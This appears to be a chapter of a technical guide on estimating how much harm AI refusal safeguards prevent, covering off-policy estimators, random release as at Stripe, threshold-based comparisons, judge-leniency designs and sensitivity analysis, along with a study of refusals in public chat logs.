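Even a perfect model leaves the variance that comes from μ(1 − μ), and large weights multiply it. Some methods therefore rely more on the model where the weights are extreme. They improve on simply clipping weights or dropping records because the model's prediction replaces the information that is removed, but they are no longer unbiased.

Wang and colleagues propose switching between estimators. The analyst uses the model's prediction alone for requests whose weight would exceed a threshold, and weighting or the doubly robust formula for the rest. The resulting bias is the model's average error on the switched requests, multiplied by their share of the traffic.

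Su, Dimakopoulou and colleagues (2019), in *Doubly robust off-policy evaluation with shrinkage*, keep every error in the correction but reduce its weight from w to

λw/(w² + λ)

where the analyst chooses λ. At λ = 0 only the model is left, and as λ grows the weights return to their full size. With λ = 100, a weight of 10 becomes 5 and a weight of 1.11 hardly changes. They derive the formula by minimising a bound on the total error that depends on how well the model fits. A more pessimistic bound, which assumes nothing about the model's quality, leads to ordinary clipping.

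The table shows how much of the example log's harm these methods recover with recorded probabilities and two flawed outcome models:

| Method | Flag included, 15% predicted instead of 20% | Flag missing, 1.5% predicted for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 3,800 | 1,514 |
| Switching at weights above 5 | 3,800 | 1,103 |
| Shrinking with λ = 100 | 4,300 | 2,956 |
| Full doubly robust estimate | 4,800 | 4,800 |

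In the first column, shrinking roughly halves the standard error, from 184 to 97, but a 95% interval around 4,300 would miss the true value. The second column is much worse because switching applies the 1.5% to the accounts for which it is most wrong. The estimate of 1,103 is below the 1,120 harms that actually occurred, so the analyst would conclude that refusals had caused 17 harms.

Wang and colleagues' rule for choosing the threshold would prevent this. It minimises the estimated variance plus the square of the worst possible bias, assuming that the model could be completely wrong about every switched request. Flagged accounts make up 20% of the traffic, so switching them could bias the harm rate by up to 20 percentage points, whereas its standard error is only 0.2 points. The rule would therefore keep the weights for these accounts and switch only for groups that send roughly 0.2% of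 requests or less in a log of this size.

Both methods did well in tests on public classification data. Su and colleagues compared estimators under 108 conditions, and shrinking usually had a lower total error than the alternatives. One of their two ways of choosing λ worked best when outcomes were fully predictable but did much worse when they were noisy. Harm is noisy in this sense, because two people can ask the same question and only one act on the answer. The outcomes in these tests were also common, and no inputs were hidden.

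*Cross-Validated Off-Policy Evaluation* (Cief, Kveton and Kompan, 2025) describes a way to choose among these methods. The procedure repeatedly splits the log in two, applies each candidate method to one part, and compares the result with an unbiased estimate from the other part. It selects the candidate that comes closest on average. On nine datasets, this was more accurate than earlier selection methods. When harms are rare, the comparison estimate may be too noisy to separate the candidates. It is also unbiased only if the probabilities are right. If the analyst has to use a propensity score estimated without the flag, the comparison estimates will centre on 1,514, and the procedure will favour whichever method reproduces that error most consistently.

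## Requests that are always refused

Recording p helps only when p is above zero. Most safeguards compare a risk score with a fixed threshold and refuse everything above it, so p = 0 for the requests scored as most dangerous. The weight 1/p is then undefined, and the log contains no answers to these requests to weight.

The sum Σ AY/p skips requests that are always refused, and nothing in the weighted estimate shows that they are missing. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, show that the estimate then measures the harm from a restricted target policy, which answers only the kinds of request that the logging policy sometimes answered. The omitted harm is a bias that doesn't shrink as the log grows. The average weight may not reveal the problem either. If the system always refuses 500 of 100,000 requests, the average weight falls from 1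 to 0.995, but chance alone moves it by about 0.004 in a log like the example. Counting the rows with p = 0 is a safer check.

### The range that a zero leaves open

Suppose that 500 of the 20,000 flagged requests in the example log ask for help growing a virus, that the system always refuses them, and that everything else stays the same. Weighting the other 99,500 requests gives 3,590 harms prevented. Refusing the 500 virus requests could have prevented anywhere from 0 to 500 more, so the total is between 3,590 and 4,090.

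In general, the harm rate under "answer everything" has two parts:

E[Y(1)] = P(p > 0) × E[Y(1) | p > 0] + P(p = 0) × E[Y(1) | p = 0]

Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, use the usual weighting or doubly robust method to estimate harm for requests that the system sometimes answers, and put limits on harm for requests that it always refuses. The share of always-refused requests that would lead to harm if answered must lie between 0 and 1, so the range for the overall harm rate is as wide as the share of requests that the system always refuses. Limits of this kind go back to Charles Manski's work in 1990.

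Sampling error widens the range further. The standard error of the 3,590 is about 178, and a 95% interval that allows for both kinds of uncertainty runs from about 3,300 to 4,380. With ten times as much traffic, the sampling error would be smaller relative to the total, but the outcomes of 5,000 virus requests would be unknown.

The range is fairly narrow here because only 0.5% of requests are always refused. If the system always refused all 20,000 flagged requests, the harm prevented could range from 80 to 20,080.

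The target policy matters too, because only the requests it would answer add to the uncertainty. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes a company that made very small loans. The company could check whether borrowers repaid loans that a human officer had approved and an AI system would have rejected, but it had no repayments to check for loans that the officer had rejected and the AI would have approved. Similarly, if a looser classifier would answer only 100 of the 500 virus requests, the harm under it is uncertain by 100 cases.

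### Narrowing the range with assumptions

Khan and colleagues discuss two assumptions that could suit a safeguard with a risk score. One is that the harm rate never falls as the score rises. Suppose the threshold is 0.9, and harm follows 30% of answers to requests that score just below it. At least 30% of the 500 virus requests would have led to harm if answered, so they add 150 to 500 harms rather than 0 to 500.

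The other assumption is smoothness, which limits how fast the harm rate can change with the score. If the rate can change by at most 2 percentage points for every 0.01 change in the score, and the virus requests have an average score of 0.95, their harm rate must be between 20% and 40%, which means 100 to 200 harms. Making both assumptions narrows the range to 150 to 200.

Nobody can check either assumption above the threshold, where there are no outcomes. Data from below the threshold can at most show that an assumption is too strict. Khan and colleagues tested smoothness on an artificial log made from a public yeast dataset. In samples of 10,000, the strictest version was always inconsistent with the data and gave no interval, and the next strictest failed in the same way about 89% of the time. Three looser versions gave intervals that contained the true value, to within one percentage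 point, in about 97% to 98% of samples. But the loosest allowed the expected outcome to go from 0 to 1 when a single feature changed by 0.2, so it ruled out very little.

The harm rate could even decrease near the top of the scale, because serious attackers disguise their requests and a blatant request may come from a bored teenager. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) notes a similar difficulty with defendants whom judges keep in jail before trial. All the methods for filling in the missing outcomes depend on assumptions that nobody can verify.

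An analyst can also choose to evaluate a policy that still refuses every request the deployed policy always refuses. *DOLCE* (2025), a paper on evaluating policies without overlap, describes target policies that multiply every request's odds of an answer by the same factor. Doubling the odds raises a probability of 0.1 to 0.18 but leaves a probability of zero unchanged, so the log supports the estimate. The estimate is valid, but it doesn't measure the harm that the permanent refusals prevent.

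### How Stripe releases blocked payments

A more direct approach is random release, in which the system answers a small, randomly chosen share of the requests it would otherwise refuse. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk recorded in 2018, Michael Manapat explains how the payments company Stripe did this with suspected card fraud.

Stripe's model gives each payment a fraud score, and in Manapat's example the system blocks payments that score above 50. If the system lets a fraudulent payment through, the cardholder eventually disputes it, so Stripe allows 60 days for the labels to arrive. If it blocks a payment, nobody finds out whether that payment was fraudulent. This made it hard to evaluate the model and to train a new one. A model trained a year later with the same method did much worse because the earlier model had removed much of the fraud from the training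 data.

Stripe's first solution was to let through a random 5% of the payments it would have blocked. Manapat uses these made-up numbers:

| | Score below 50 | Score above 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| Let through | 900,000 | 5,000 |
| Fraudulent, among those let through | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| Weight | 1 | 20 |
| Estimated fraudulent payments | 10,000 | 80,000 |

Four-fifths of the released payments were fraudulent, so the model's precision, the share of its blocks that are correct, is 0.8. Its recall, the share of all fraud that it catches, is 80,000/90,000, or 0.89. Of the 80,000 frauds it caught, the 4,000 that were released still happened, so the blocks prevented about 76,000.

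Manapat considers a flat 5% wasteful. A payment with a score of 51 is a close call, and its outcome helps Stripe decide where to put the threshold, whereas a payment with a score of 100 is almost certainly fraudulent. The improved version therefore releases many payments just above 50, fewer at 80, and perhaps one in 1,000 or 10,000 at 100. The log stores the release probability for every payment. This is Manapat's small example, with the blocked payment included:

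| Payment | Score | Chance of being allowed | What the system did | Outcome | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | Allowed | Legitimate | 1 |
| 2 | 45 | 1 | Allowed | Fraud | 1 |
| 3 | 55 | 0.3 | Blocked | Unknown | – |
| 4 | 65 | 0.2 | Allowed | Fraud | 5 |
| 5 | Between 50 and 62 | 0.25 | Allowed | Legitimate | 4 |

The payments that scored above 50 and have known outcomes have a total weight of 9. Fraud accounts for 5 of that, so precision is 5/9. All the fraud has a total weight of 6, of which 5 is above the threshold, so recall is 5/6. Payment 4 represents itself and four similar frauds that the system blocked, so the number of frauds prevented is four.

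The same log can evaluate other thresholds. Blocking above 62 would have a precision of 1 and the same recall of 5/6, while blocking above 40 would have a precision of 6/10 and a recall of 1. A log with random releases can test any number of candidates, whereas an ordinary A/B test compares only the versions that are running.

Two of Manapat's practical warnings also apply to refusals. A fraudster may try the same card ten times in a row, so Stripe has to release or block the whole session. When Stripe tracked precision and recall over a rolling 90-day window, the figures fluctuated because a single released payment with a score of 100 could have a weight of 10,000. Manapat suggests measuring the uncertainty by bootstrapping: drawing rows from the log at random with replacement, recalculating the result, and repeating this perhaps 1,000 times. Like the usual 95% interval, a bootstrap interval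 is too narrow if the log contains no heavily weighted fraud.

### What a precise estimate costs

Suppose that K of the always-refused requests would lead to harm if answered, and the system releases each request with a small probability g. About H = gK harms then occur. Each has a weight of 1/g, so the estimate of K is H/g, with a variance of about H/g². Its relative standard error is

(√H/g) / (H/g) = 1/√H

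To get a relative standard error of r, the company must therefore let about 1/r² harms happen:

| Relative standard error | Harms that must occur |
|---|---|
| 20% | 25 |
| 10% | 100 |
| 5% | 400 |
| 1% | 10,000 |

A larger log doesn't reduce the number of harms needed for a given precision. If 50,000 of the refused requests would lead to harm, releasing 0.2% of them causes about 100 harms and gives a relative standard error of 10%. With ten times as many requests, the company can get the same precision by releasing only 0.02%, but this still causes about 100 harms. The estimate from the example log had a relative error of 5% because 400 harms had followed answers to flagged accounts.

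For fraud, this cost can be acceptable. Manapat imagines a risk team that deliberately allows $10,000 a month in fraud losses to evaluate the model. If the average fraud costs $100, the team can let through 100 frauds a month, which gives a standard error of 10%.

The next question is whether the company could do better by releasing some requests more often than others. Write gᵢ for the release probability of request i, and add up over the K requests that would lead to harm. The expected number of harms is Σ gᵢ and the variance of the estimate is about Σ 1/gᵢ. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that

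(Σ gᵢ) × (Σ 1/gᵢ) ≥ K²

with equality only when all the gᵢ are the same. For a given number of harms, uniform release therefore gives the lowest variance.

Suppose there are two kinds of refused request, and 1,000 of each kind would lead to harm. Releasing 5% of both kinds causes 100 harms and gives a standard error of about 200 for the estimated total. Releasing 9% of one kind and 1% of the other also causes 100 harms, but the standard error is about 333. Stripe's falling curve is sensible for choosing a threshold but inefficient for estimating how much fraud the blocks prevent in total.

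This changes if some harms are worse than others. Give each harm a severity sᵢ, and suppose the company wants to estimate the number of harms while limiting the expected damage, Σ sᵢgᵢ. The inequality becomes

(Σ sᵢgᵢ) × (Σ 1/gᵢ) ≥ (Σ √sᵢ)²

with equality when gᵢ is proportional to 1/√sᵢ. A harm that is 100 times as bad should get a tenth of the release probability. Suppose that one kind of harm in the last example has a severity of 1 and the other has a severity of 100. Uniform release at 5% causes 5,050 units of damage. Releasing 27.5% of the mild kind and 2.75% of the severe kind gives the same standard error for 3,025 units.

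If the company wants to estimate the total damage prevented instead of the number of harms, each harm counts sᵢ times, and the same algebra makes the best release probability proportional to √sᵢ. The company would then release the most severe cases most often. Minimizing variance for a given amount of damage can therefore lead to a policy that few people would accept.

Often no harm will follow any of the releases. If the true harm rate is μ, the chance of seeing no harm in m independent releases is (1 − μ)ᵐ. This equals 5% when μ is about 3/m, so 3/m is the 95% upper limit on the harm rate. If the company released 100 of the 500 virus requests and no harm followed, the limit would be 3%, and the uncertainty would shrink from 500 cases to about 15. This assumes that the company would have noticed any harm. If it notices only 40% of harms, the limit is 7.5/m.

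Further releases become less valuable as results come in. Wei (2021), in *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels*, studies a decision-maker who sees outcomes only after one of two possible decisions and weighs the immediate loss from learning against its future benefit. When individual features play no role, the best policy uses a threshold that gets stricter as outcomes accumulate. A safeguard following this approach would release more requests at first and fewer later.

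### When the logging policy aims only for precision

Douglas and colleagues ask what action probabilities would make the weighted estimate as precise as possible. They write for companies like Spotify, where the outcome is a "reward", such as a user playing a recommended song. If the company knows nothing about the target policy or the rewards, the safest choice is to pick every action with equal probability. If it knows both, each action's probability should be proportional to

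π × √μ

where π is the target policy's probability of taking that action and μ is the chance that a reward follows.

The formula is useful for songs but has alarming results for refusals, where the "reward" is harm. Douglas and colleagues prove that their optimal logging policy never earns less reward than the target policy. This benefits a music service, but for refusals it means at least as much harm. Suppose the target policy answers half of all requests at random, and harm follows 20% of answers and 1% of refusals. The logging policy that gives the most precise estimate answers 82% of requests, and its harm rate is 16.5%, compared with 10.5% under the target policy. If the target policy is to answer everything, the best logging policy is the same, so the company would answer every request and count the harms.

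The work on logging policies therefore doesn't say how much to release when harm is a cost. But one of its results is helpful for very small release rates. Releasing is certain to lower the mean squared error, compared with never releasing, if the release probability is above

1 / (μ × (n + 1))

where n is the number of requests of that kind. For the 500 virus requests with a harm rate of 20%, this is about 1%, the rate at which the company should expect one harm. Below that, the estimate will usually be zero, and occasionally far too high.

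### The ethics of release

One argument for randomly releasing some requests is that refusals also hurt people. According to Stripe's *How we built it*, about one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, and the system wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments. Even if it caught all the fraud, about half of the payments it blocked would be legitimate. Anthropic acknowledges blocking many benign requests, which can hurt people such as a virologist who needs help with a vaccine. Without releasing some requests, the company can't tell how much harm its refusals prevent in return.

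The case for randomizing is strongest when a company has already decided to loosen its safeguard, as Anthropic did for biology queries in August 2026. The company can first apply the change to a random 5% of the affected requests for a few weeks. This exposes the public to less risk than making the whole change at once, and it produces a log with known refusal probabilities.

The main argument against letting some of these requests through at random is that other people bear the risk. In a study of Facebook, *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022) point out that leaving some users unmoderated means leaving up content that may hurt others, and that malicious actors could exploit the randomization. Similarly, someone whose router is hacked with an AI's help never agreed to take part in the experiment. An AI company also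 can't undo an injury, whereas a payments company that allows a fraud can refund the victims.

An attacker can keep retrying a refused request until the system randomly releases it. Using one random draw for the whole episode prevents this, unless the attacker opens new accounts. Not telling users that releases happen also helps, but it makes the experiment harder to defend to the public.

For moderate and reversible harms, such as spam or small frauds, a company could reasonably decide to accept 100 extra cases for the sake of what it would learn. For catastrophic harms, such as an engineered pandemic, no number of extra cases is acceptable. To show that fewer than one in a million answers to a certain kind of request would lead to a catastrophe, the company would need 3 million releases with no catastrophe. If the true rate is exactly one in a million, that many releases would have a 95%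 chance of causing at least one. A release programme small enough to be safe would be far too small for the company to learn anything useful about the rate. For these requests p should stay at zero, and the company has to accept a wide range of possible values or look for evidence elsewhere.

### Requests on either side of the threshold

A fixed threshold lets us compare requests that score just below it with requests that score just above it. If the threshold is 0.5, the system answers a request that scores 0.499 and refuses one that scores 0.501, though the two are almost equally suspicious. Any difference in harm between the two groups should therefore be due to the refusal. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

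In practice the threshold rarely decides everything, because the model also refuses some requests that the classifier lets through. Suppose that the share of requests answered drops from 80% to 10% at the threshold, and the harm rate drops from 3.2% to 0.4%. Dividing the drop in harm by the drop in answers gives

(3.2% − 0.4%) / (80% − 10%) = 4%

so refusing prevents four harms per 100 requests among those for which the threshold makes the difference.

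Horta Ribeiro and colleagues applied this method to 412 million Facebook comments by American adults from June to August 2022. A classifier scored each comment for violence and incitement. Facebook hid comments that scored above one threshold, so only readers who changed their settings saw them. It deleted comments that scored above a higher threshold and warned the people who wrote them. Other systems and user reports could change what happened to a comment, so the study divided the change in behaviour by the change in the chance of deletion, as above.

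Among users with no recent violations, deleting a comment reduced the number of their comments that Facebook hid or deleted over the next seven days by 0.12, roughly half the average of 0.23 for users just below the threshold. The effect was still there after 28 days, although by then users were no longer clearly commenting less. In threads with 20 or fewer comments, deletion also reduced rule-breaking by other participants. Hiding a comment had no clear effect.

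The study avoided the ethical problem of random release because it used only decisions Facebook was already making. But the results apply only to comments near the thresholds, and the most violent comments score far above them. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues also note that they could compare deletion only with hiding, because Facebook already hid comments just below the deletion threshold. A safeguard that sends moderately risky requests to a weaker model would have the same limitation, because a comparison at its upper threshold would show only how much more harm a refusal prevents than the weaker model's answer does.

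Users' responses to refusals can also bias the comparison. Someone who rewords a request until it gets through will often end up just below the threshold. Requests just below the threshold may therefore come from determined attackers more often than requests just above it, in which case the comparison will overstate how much harm refusing prevents. Using only the first request in each episode reduces this bias.

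### The approximate propensity score

Many safeguards use several inputs, so the boundary between answering and refusing is more complicated than a single cutoff. *Algorithm is Experiment* (Narita and Yata, 2021) generalizes the threshold method to such rules. It defines the approximate propensity score at a point x as the limit of the average probability of treatment (here, an answer) in a neighbourhood around x as the neighbourhood shrinks to x.

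Suppose the system refuses a request if its risk score is above 0.5 and the account is less than 30 days old. For a request well inside the refused region, all similar requests are also refused, so the approximate propensity score is 0. On a straight edge of the region, half of similar requests are answered, so the propensity score is 0.5. At the corner, three quarters are answered, so it is 0.75. Narita and Yata prove that the effect of the decision at a point can be learned from the data only if the approximate propensity score there is strictly between 0 and 1.

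The analyst can calculate it by simulation:

1. Rescale the inputs so that they all vary by similar amounts.
2. For each logged request, draw many random points within a small distance of its inputs.
3. Run the safeguard's rule on each point and record the share answered.
4. Keep only the requests for which this share is between 0 and 1.
5. Compare harm after answers and refusals among these requests, adjusting for the share.

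If the model sometimes refuses a request that the rule would allow, the last step uses the rule's decision to isolate the part of the difference that the rule causes. The method requires the exact rule and numerical inputs. For a classifier that takes text directly as input, it is unclear what a small random change to a request would be.

Narita and Yata used the method to study American hospitals that received pandemic relief under a formula. A simple comparison suggested that each extra $1 million let a hospital treat 5.58 more COVID-19 patients. Estimates using the approximate score ranged from about one to four fewer patients, and Narita and Yata concluded that the money had little or no effect.

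*Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (Narita, Okumura and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to estimate the results of any target policy, even when the logging policy involves no chance. The online marketplace Mercari used a fixed rule to decide which customers got a coupon, and the method predicted that offering the coupon to more customers would increase revenue by more than it cost.

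To estimate effects for customers far from the boundary, Narita and colleagues assume that the difference between two actions' effects is the same for everyone. This could be roughly true of coupons, but a safeguard exists because some requests are much more dangerous to answer than others. If refusing prevents four harms per 100 requests at the boundary, the assumption implies that answering the 500 virus requests would have caused 20 harms, but if their true harm rate is 30%, it would have caused 150. Without the assumption, the method estimates the effect only at the boundary, which is still enough to evaluate a small change in the threshold.

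### Strict and lenient decision-makers

Researchers who study bail call the problem of missing outcomes "selective labels". A judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial, and only a released defendant can fail to appear in court. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, approaches this problem using differences in how often judges release defendants.

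Suppose two judges each get 1,000 similar cases, assigned at random. The lenient judge releases 900 defendants and the strict one releases 800. To compare an algorithm with the strict judge, the researchers start with the lenient judge's 900 and use the algorithm to pick the 100 riskiest for detention. They then compare how many of the remaining 800 and how many of the strict judge's 800 failed to appear. This method, which they call "contraction", requires no guesses about missing outcomes because it only removes people from a group whose outcomes are known.

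An AI company could do something similar by randomly assigning traffic to two thresholds. Suppose the lenient version answers 90% of requests and harm follows 2% of all its requests, while the strict version answers 80% and harm follows 1.2% of all its requests. If no harm follows a refusal, then harm follows 8% (0.8/10) of the extra requests that the lenient version answers. But both versions refuse the other 10% of requests, so the harm rate if every request were answered could be anywhere from 2% to 12%.

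*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) uses the nearly random assignment of judges to estimate the average risk of misconduct among all defendants, including those whom judges detained. It extrapolates from the pattern across judges to a hypothetical judge who releases everyone. If a third version of the safeguard answered 70% of requests and had a harm rate of 0.6%, the harm rates at 70%, 80% and 90% would be 0.6%, 1.2% and 2%. A straight line through the last two points gives 2.8% at 100%, and a curve through all three gives 3%. Both are plausible, but the true figure could be much higher because even the lenient version rates the last 10% of requests as too dangerous to answer.

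Comparing human decision-makers is harder, because a lenient judge may still detain some people whom a strict judge would release. *A Sharp Test for the Judge Leniency Design* (2024) tested the design's usual assumptions on 331,971 criminal cases in Philadelphia, randomly assigned to eight judges. The test rejected them for three of four types of offence, but not when all the cases were combined. A company that compares strict and lenient human reviewers should therefore check each kind of request separately. Two thresholds on the same risk score avoid this problem, because the stricter threshold refuses everything that the lenient one does.

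### Grading answers that nobody receives

If a request is too dangerous to answer publicly, the company can still run the model on it in a closed system with the classifier switched off, then ask experts whether the withheld answer would have helped someone cause harm.

Suppose experts grade answers to all 500 virus requests and find that the model itself refuses 300, gives answers that are wrong or too vague to use for 80, and gives real help for 120. If only a helpful answer can lead to harm, and the experts have made no mistakes, the 500 requests could have caused at most 120 harms. This would narrow the range for the number of harms prevented by refusals in the example log from between 3,590 and 4,090 to between 3,590 and 3,710.

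The lower end doesn't move, because the experts judge the content of the answers and not the consequences. The 120 users might all have been students, or one might have been planning an attack. A company could assume that users above the threshold act on helpful answers as often as users just below it, but this again extends a pattern to people it has no evidence about.

Even the upper limit depends on how realistic the test is. A real user could have asked follow-up questions, corrected the model's mistakes or combined the answer with help from elsewhere, so experts who see a single vague reply may underestimate what the user could have obtained. Experts can continue the conversation, but they have to guess what the user would have said. The test also leaves the company with working answers to dangerous questions, which it must protect from theft or delete once the experts have graded them.

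## Logs that contain no probabilities

Most chat logs contain neither random releases nor a record of p. They may still contain useful chance variation, because the same model can refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer it in another. Kireyev's *RAW* study treats these differences as a natural experiment. If only chance decided which of two identical prompts the model refused, comparing what happened after each one shows the effect of the refusal.

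### Refusals that vary by chance

Kireyev used two public collections of conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, which together cover 15 models. Four GPT models each appear in two sets of conversations, so there are 19 combinations of model and log to analyse.

For each conversation, Kireyev recorded whether the model refused the user's first message and whether the user then wrote again. A language model labelled the refusals. An embedding model represented the content of each first message as 1,024 numbers, and OpenAI's moderation tool added a score for how risky the text looked. Kireyev kept only messages with a moderation score above 0.01, because refusals are concentrated there. Machine-learning models then used these 1,025 numbers to estimate the chance of a refusal and the chance that the user would continue. A doubly robust estimator combined the two estimates to calculate the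 average effect of refusal on whether the user continued, among the conversations that the model refused.

One prompt in the GPT-4-Turbo log asked for a story based on the film *Encanto* in which a character hypnotises her cousin. It appears word for word in ten conversations, and the model refused in nine and answered in one. If the true chance of refusal was 90%, the answered conversation should stand for nine refused ones. But the fitted model put the chance at only 49.7% for that conversation, so it stood for about one. An estimated score draws on similar prompts and can be far off for any particular prompt.

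Thirteen of the 19 combinations met Kireyev's standards for precision, which included at least 500 refusals and a 95% interval no more than 12 percentage points wide, calculated as if all conversations were independent. In seven of the 13, a refusal lowered the chance that the user continued, by 3 to 17 points. The other six showed no clear effect. Here are some of the results, including one that failed the standards. The intervals for the others are wider than the ones Kireyev used for the 12-point test, because they also allow for repeated users or near-identical prompts:

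| Model and log | Refusals | Effect on continued use (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version, risky prompts | 884 | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 |
| GPT-4o, general traffic | 540 | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 |
| GPT-4o, risky prompts | 1,952 | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 |
| Koala-13b | 898 | −3.1 | −6.4 to +0.2 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, risky prompts | 2,613 | +8.2 | −5.9 to +22.2 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat (excluded) | 1,608 | −24.5 | −36.1 to −12.9 |

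With Koala-13b, users were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal than after an answer, but adjusting for the prompts reduces the gap to 3 points, and it could be zero. People who send risky prompts tend to leave sooner whatever the model replies, so most of the raw gap comes from differences in the prompts rather than from the refusals.

Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of the risky prompts, and for nearly half of them the estimated chance of refusal was above 90%, which left few answers to compare with the refusals. Kireyev notes that an operator may learn the least from the logs of the models whose refusals it most wants to study.

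### What users did after a refusal

These figures measure whether someone sent another message, not whether harm occurred. That message could be a thank-you, a complaint or another attempt to get the same thing.

To find out which, Kireyev had a language model classify the follow-up messages. In the GPT-3.5-turbo log, 78% of the non-empty messages after a refusal retried the request or escalated it, for example by asking the model to play a character with no rules. The share across all 13 combinations was also 78%. Similar behavior was common after answers, where 89% of follow-ups repeated, refined or escalated the previous request. The difference was clearer for escalation alone, which made up 17.3% of non-empty follow-ups to refusals in the GPT-3.5-turbo log, compared with 4.6% of those to answers.

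Another 41% of follow-ups to refusals in that log were empty messages, which make the model try again. In a spot check, the model often then wrote what it had just refused to write, so the refusal only delayed the answer by a few seconds.

Retries also affect the comparison between matching prompts. In the three largest WildChat logs, 77% to 84% of the closely matched pairs came from the same IP address, so often the same person probably got a refusal in one conversation and an answer in the other. Comparing the two conversations makes some sense for studying continued use but very little for studying harm, because someone who has the answer can act on it whatever the model does in the other conversation. An analyst studying harm would have to combine these conversations into one episode, which would remove much of the variation the method relies on.

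### Using the method to measure harm

The method assumes that the safeguard's decision depends on nothing relevant to harm except what the analyst has included in X. This is fairly plausible for Kireyev's data. The study covers only replies to first messages, so there is no earlier conversation to affect the decision, and WildChat served nearly all its conversations at the same temperature. But LMSYS let users change the temperature and didn't record their choice, so one input to the decision is missing from its logs.

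The embedding can also omit information that affects whether the model refuses, such as the signs of a jailbreak attempt that Kireyev mentions. If those signs make the model more likely to refuse, the refused requests are more dangerous than their embeddings indicate, and the estimate of prevented harm will be too low. If the jailbreak works, the answered requests are the more dangerous ones, and the estimate will be too high.

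A company's own safeguard may also use information such as the account's history, so identical prompts can get different verdicts for reasons other than chance, as in the example log. Comparing a strict model's log with a lenient model's wouldn't solve this, because attackers can choose the lenient model. Jin and Syrgkanis study this kind of confounding.

The GPT-4-Turbo log is the largest in the study, with about 30,500 answers to risky prompts. If harm followed one answer in 1,000, the log would contain about 30 harms, and the estimate's relative standard error would be at least 18%, even if all the harms had equal weights.

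The other problem is deciding what counts as a refusal. Kireyev checked the labels with a second judge, which agreed with the first on 89% of replies overall. But for GPT-4o-mini on general traffic, the second judge labelled as answers 82% of the replies that the first had labelled refusals, perhaps because this model often declines part of a request and helps with the rest. A partial answer can lead to harm, so an estimate of prevented harm could depend heavily on which judge the analyst uses.

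### Sensitivity analysis

A sensitivity analysis can show how large the bias from a hidden input could be if the input had no more than a given influence, though it can't remove that bias. *Sensitivity analysis for inverse probability weighting estimators via the percentile bootstrap* (Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya, 2017) traces the first formal sensitivity analysis to Cornfield and colleagues in 1959. Ronald Fisher had suggested that a genetic predisposition might explain the link between smoking and lung cancer. Cornfield and colleagues calculated that, to explain the link, the predisposition would have to be nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. Such a large difference seemed unlikely, which strengthened the case against smoking.

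Paul Rosenbaum's later version uses the odds of an answer, p/(1 − p). It assumes that for any two requests with the same X, these odds differ by at most a factor of Γ (gamma):

1/Γ ≤ [p₁/(1 − p₁)] / [p₂/(1 − p₂)] ≤ Γ

At Γ = 1, requests that look the same have the same chance of an answer, so there is no hidden confounding. The analyst then raises Γ until the worst case it allows would make the estimated effect statistically insignificant. *Comparison of Methods for Sensitivity Analysis of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* calls this Γ the "sensitivity value".

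Kireyev counts a value of 3 or more as strong, and six of the 13 combinations reach it. The highest value is 6.3, for the March 2023 version of GPT-4. However, two of the six, Koala-13b and GPT-4o-mini on general traffic, have no clear effect in the main analysis.

GPT-4o-mini's sensitivity value of 4.9 comes from a cruder comparison, which matched conversations only by moderation score and found an effect of −13 points. Adjusting for prompt content as well reduced the effect to −1 point. The cruder estimate was therefore confounded by prompt content, which was recorded in the log, despite its high sensitivity value.

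A threshold of 3 is also low for a safeguard. In the example log, answering ordinary accounts 90% of the time and flagged ones 10% of the time is enough to make the odds of an answer differ 81-fold, from 9 to 1/9, depending on the missing flag. Cornfield's argument was convincing because few people could believe in a gene with so much influence. But a company designs its safeguard so that signs of danger strongly affect the decision.

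### The effect of Γ on the weights

*Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) uses a version of Γ that suits weighting better. It limits how far the odds given by the true probability can be from those given by the propensity score e(X). In the example log, every request has a score of 0.74, or odds of 2.85. The true odds are 3.2 times as high for ordinary accounts and 25.6 times lower for flagged accounts.

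Γ = 3 allows more hidden confounding in Kallus and Zhou's version than in Rosenbaum's. If two requests can each differ from the same score by a factor of up to three, they can differ from each other by a factor of up to nine.

Their limit on the odds leads to a limit on the weight w of each answered request:

1 + (1/e(X) − 1)/Γ ≤ w ≤ 1 + Γ(1/e(X) − 1)

The 1 is the answered request itself, and the rest is the number of refused requests that request represents. Γ multiplies or divides only this second part. If no harm follows refusals, the harm prevented is the sum of the second parts over all recorded harms, so a hidden input within the limit can make the estimate wrong by at most a factor of Γ.

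The estimated score gives 394 harms prevented in the example log, when the true number is 3,680. The possible range depends on Γ as follows:

| Γ in Kallus and Zhou's version | Harms prevented |
|---|---|
| 1 | 394 |
| 3 | 131 to 1,181 |
| 9.4 | 42 to 3,680 |
| 25.6 | 15 to 10,080 |

An analyst who chose Γ = 3 would report a range whose upper end is less than a third of the true figure. The range for Γ = 25.6 contains the true figure but is too wide to be very useful.

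The range already includes the true figure at about 9.4 because Kallus and Zhou define the true probability as the chance of an answer given X and the potential outcome, which averages over the flag. The system answered only 23% of the requests that would lead to harm, so their odds of being answered are 9.4 times lower than the score implies. An engineer comparing the two kinds of account would get 25.6, which is safe but more cautious than necessary.

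Without p, nobody can estimate Γ from the log. Kallus and Zhou suggest choosing it by leaving out a variable the log contains and seeing how much the scores change. If leaving out the topic changes the odds of an answer by up to a factor of four, the analyst can ask whether account history is likely to matter more. This works poorly when the safeguard depends mostly on things the log omits. The company's engineers can do better if they still have the decision code, because they can change the flag and see how the odds change.

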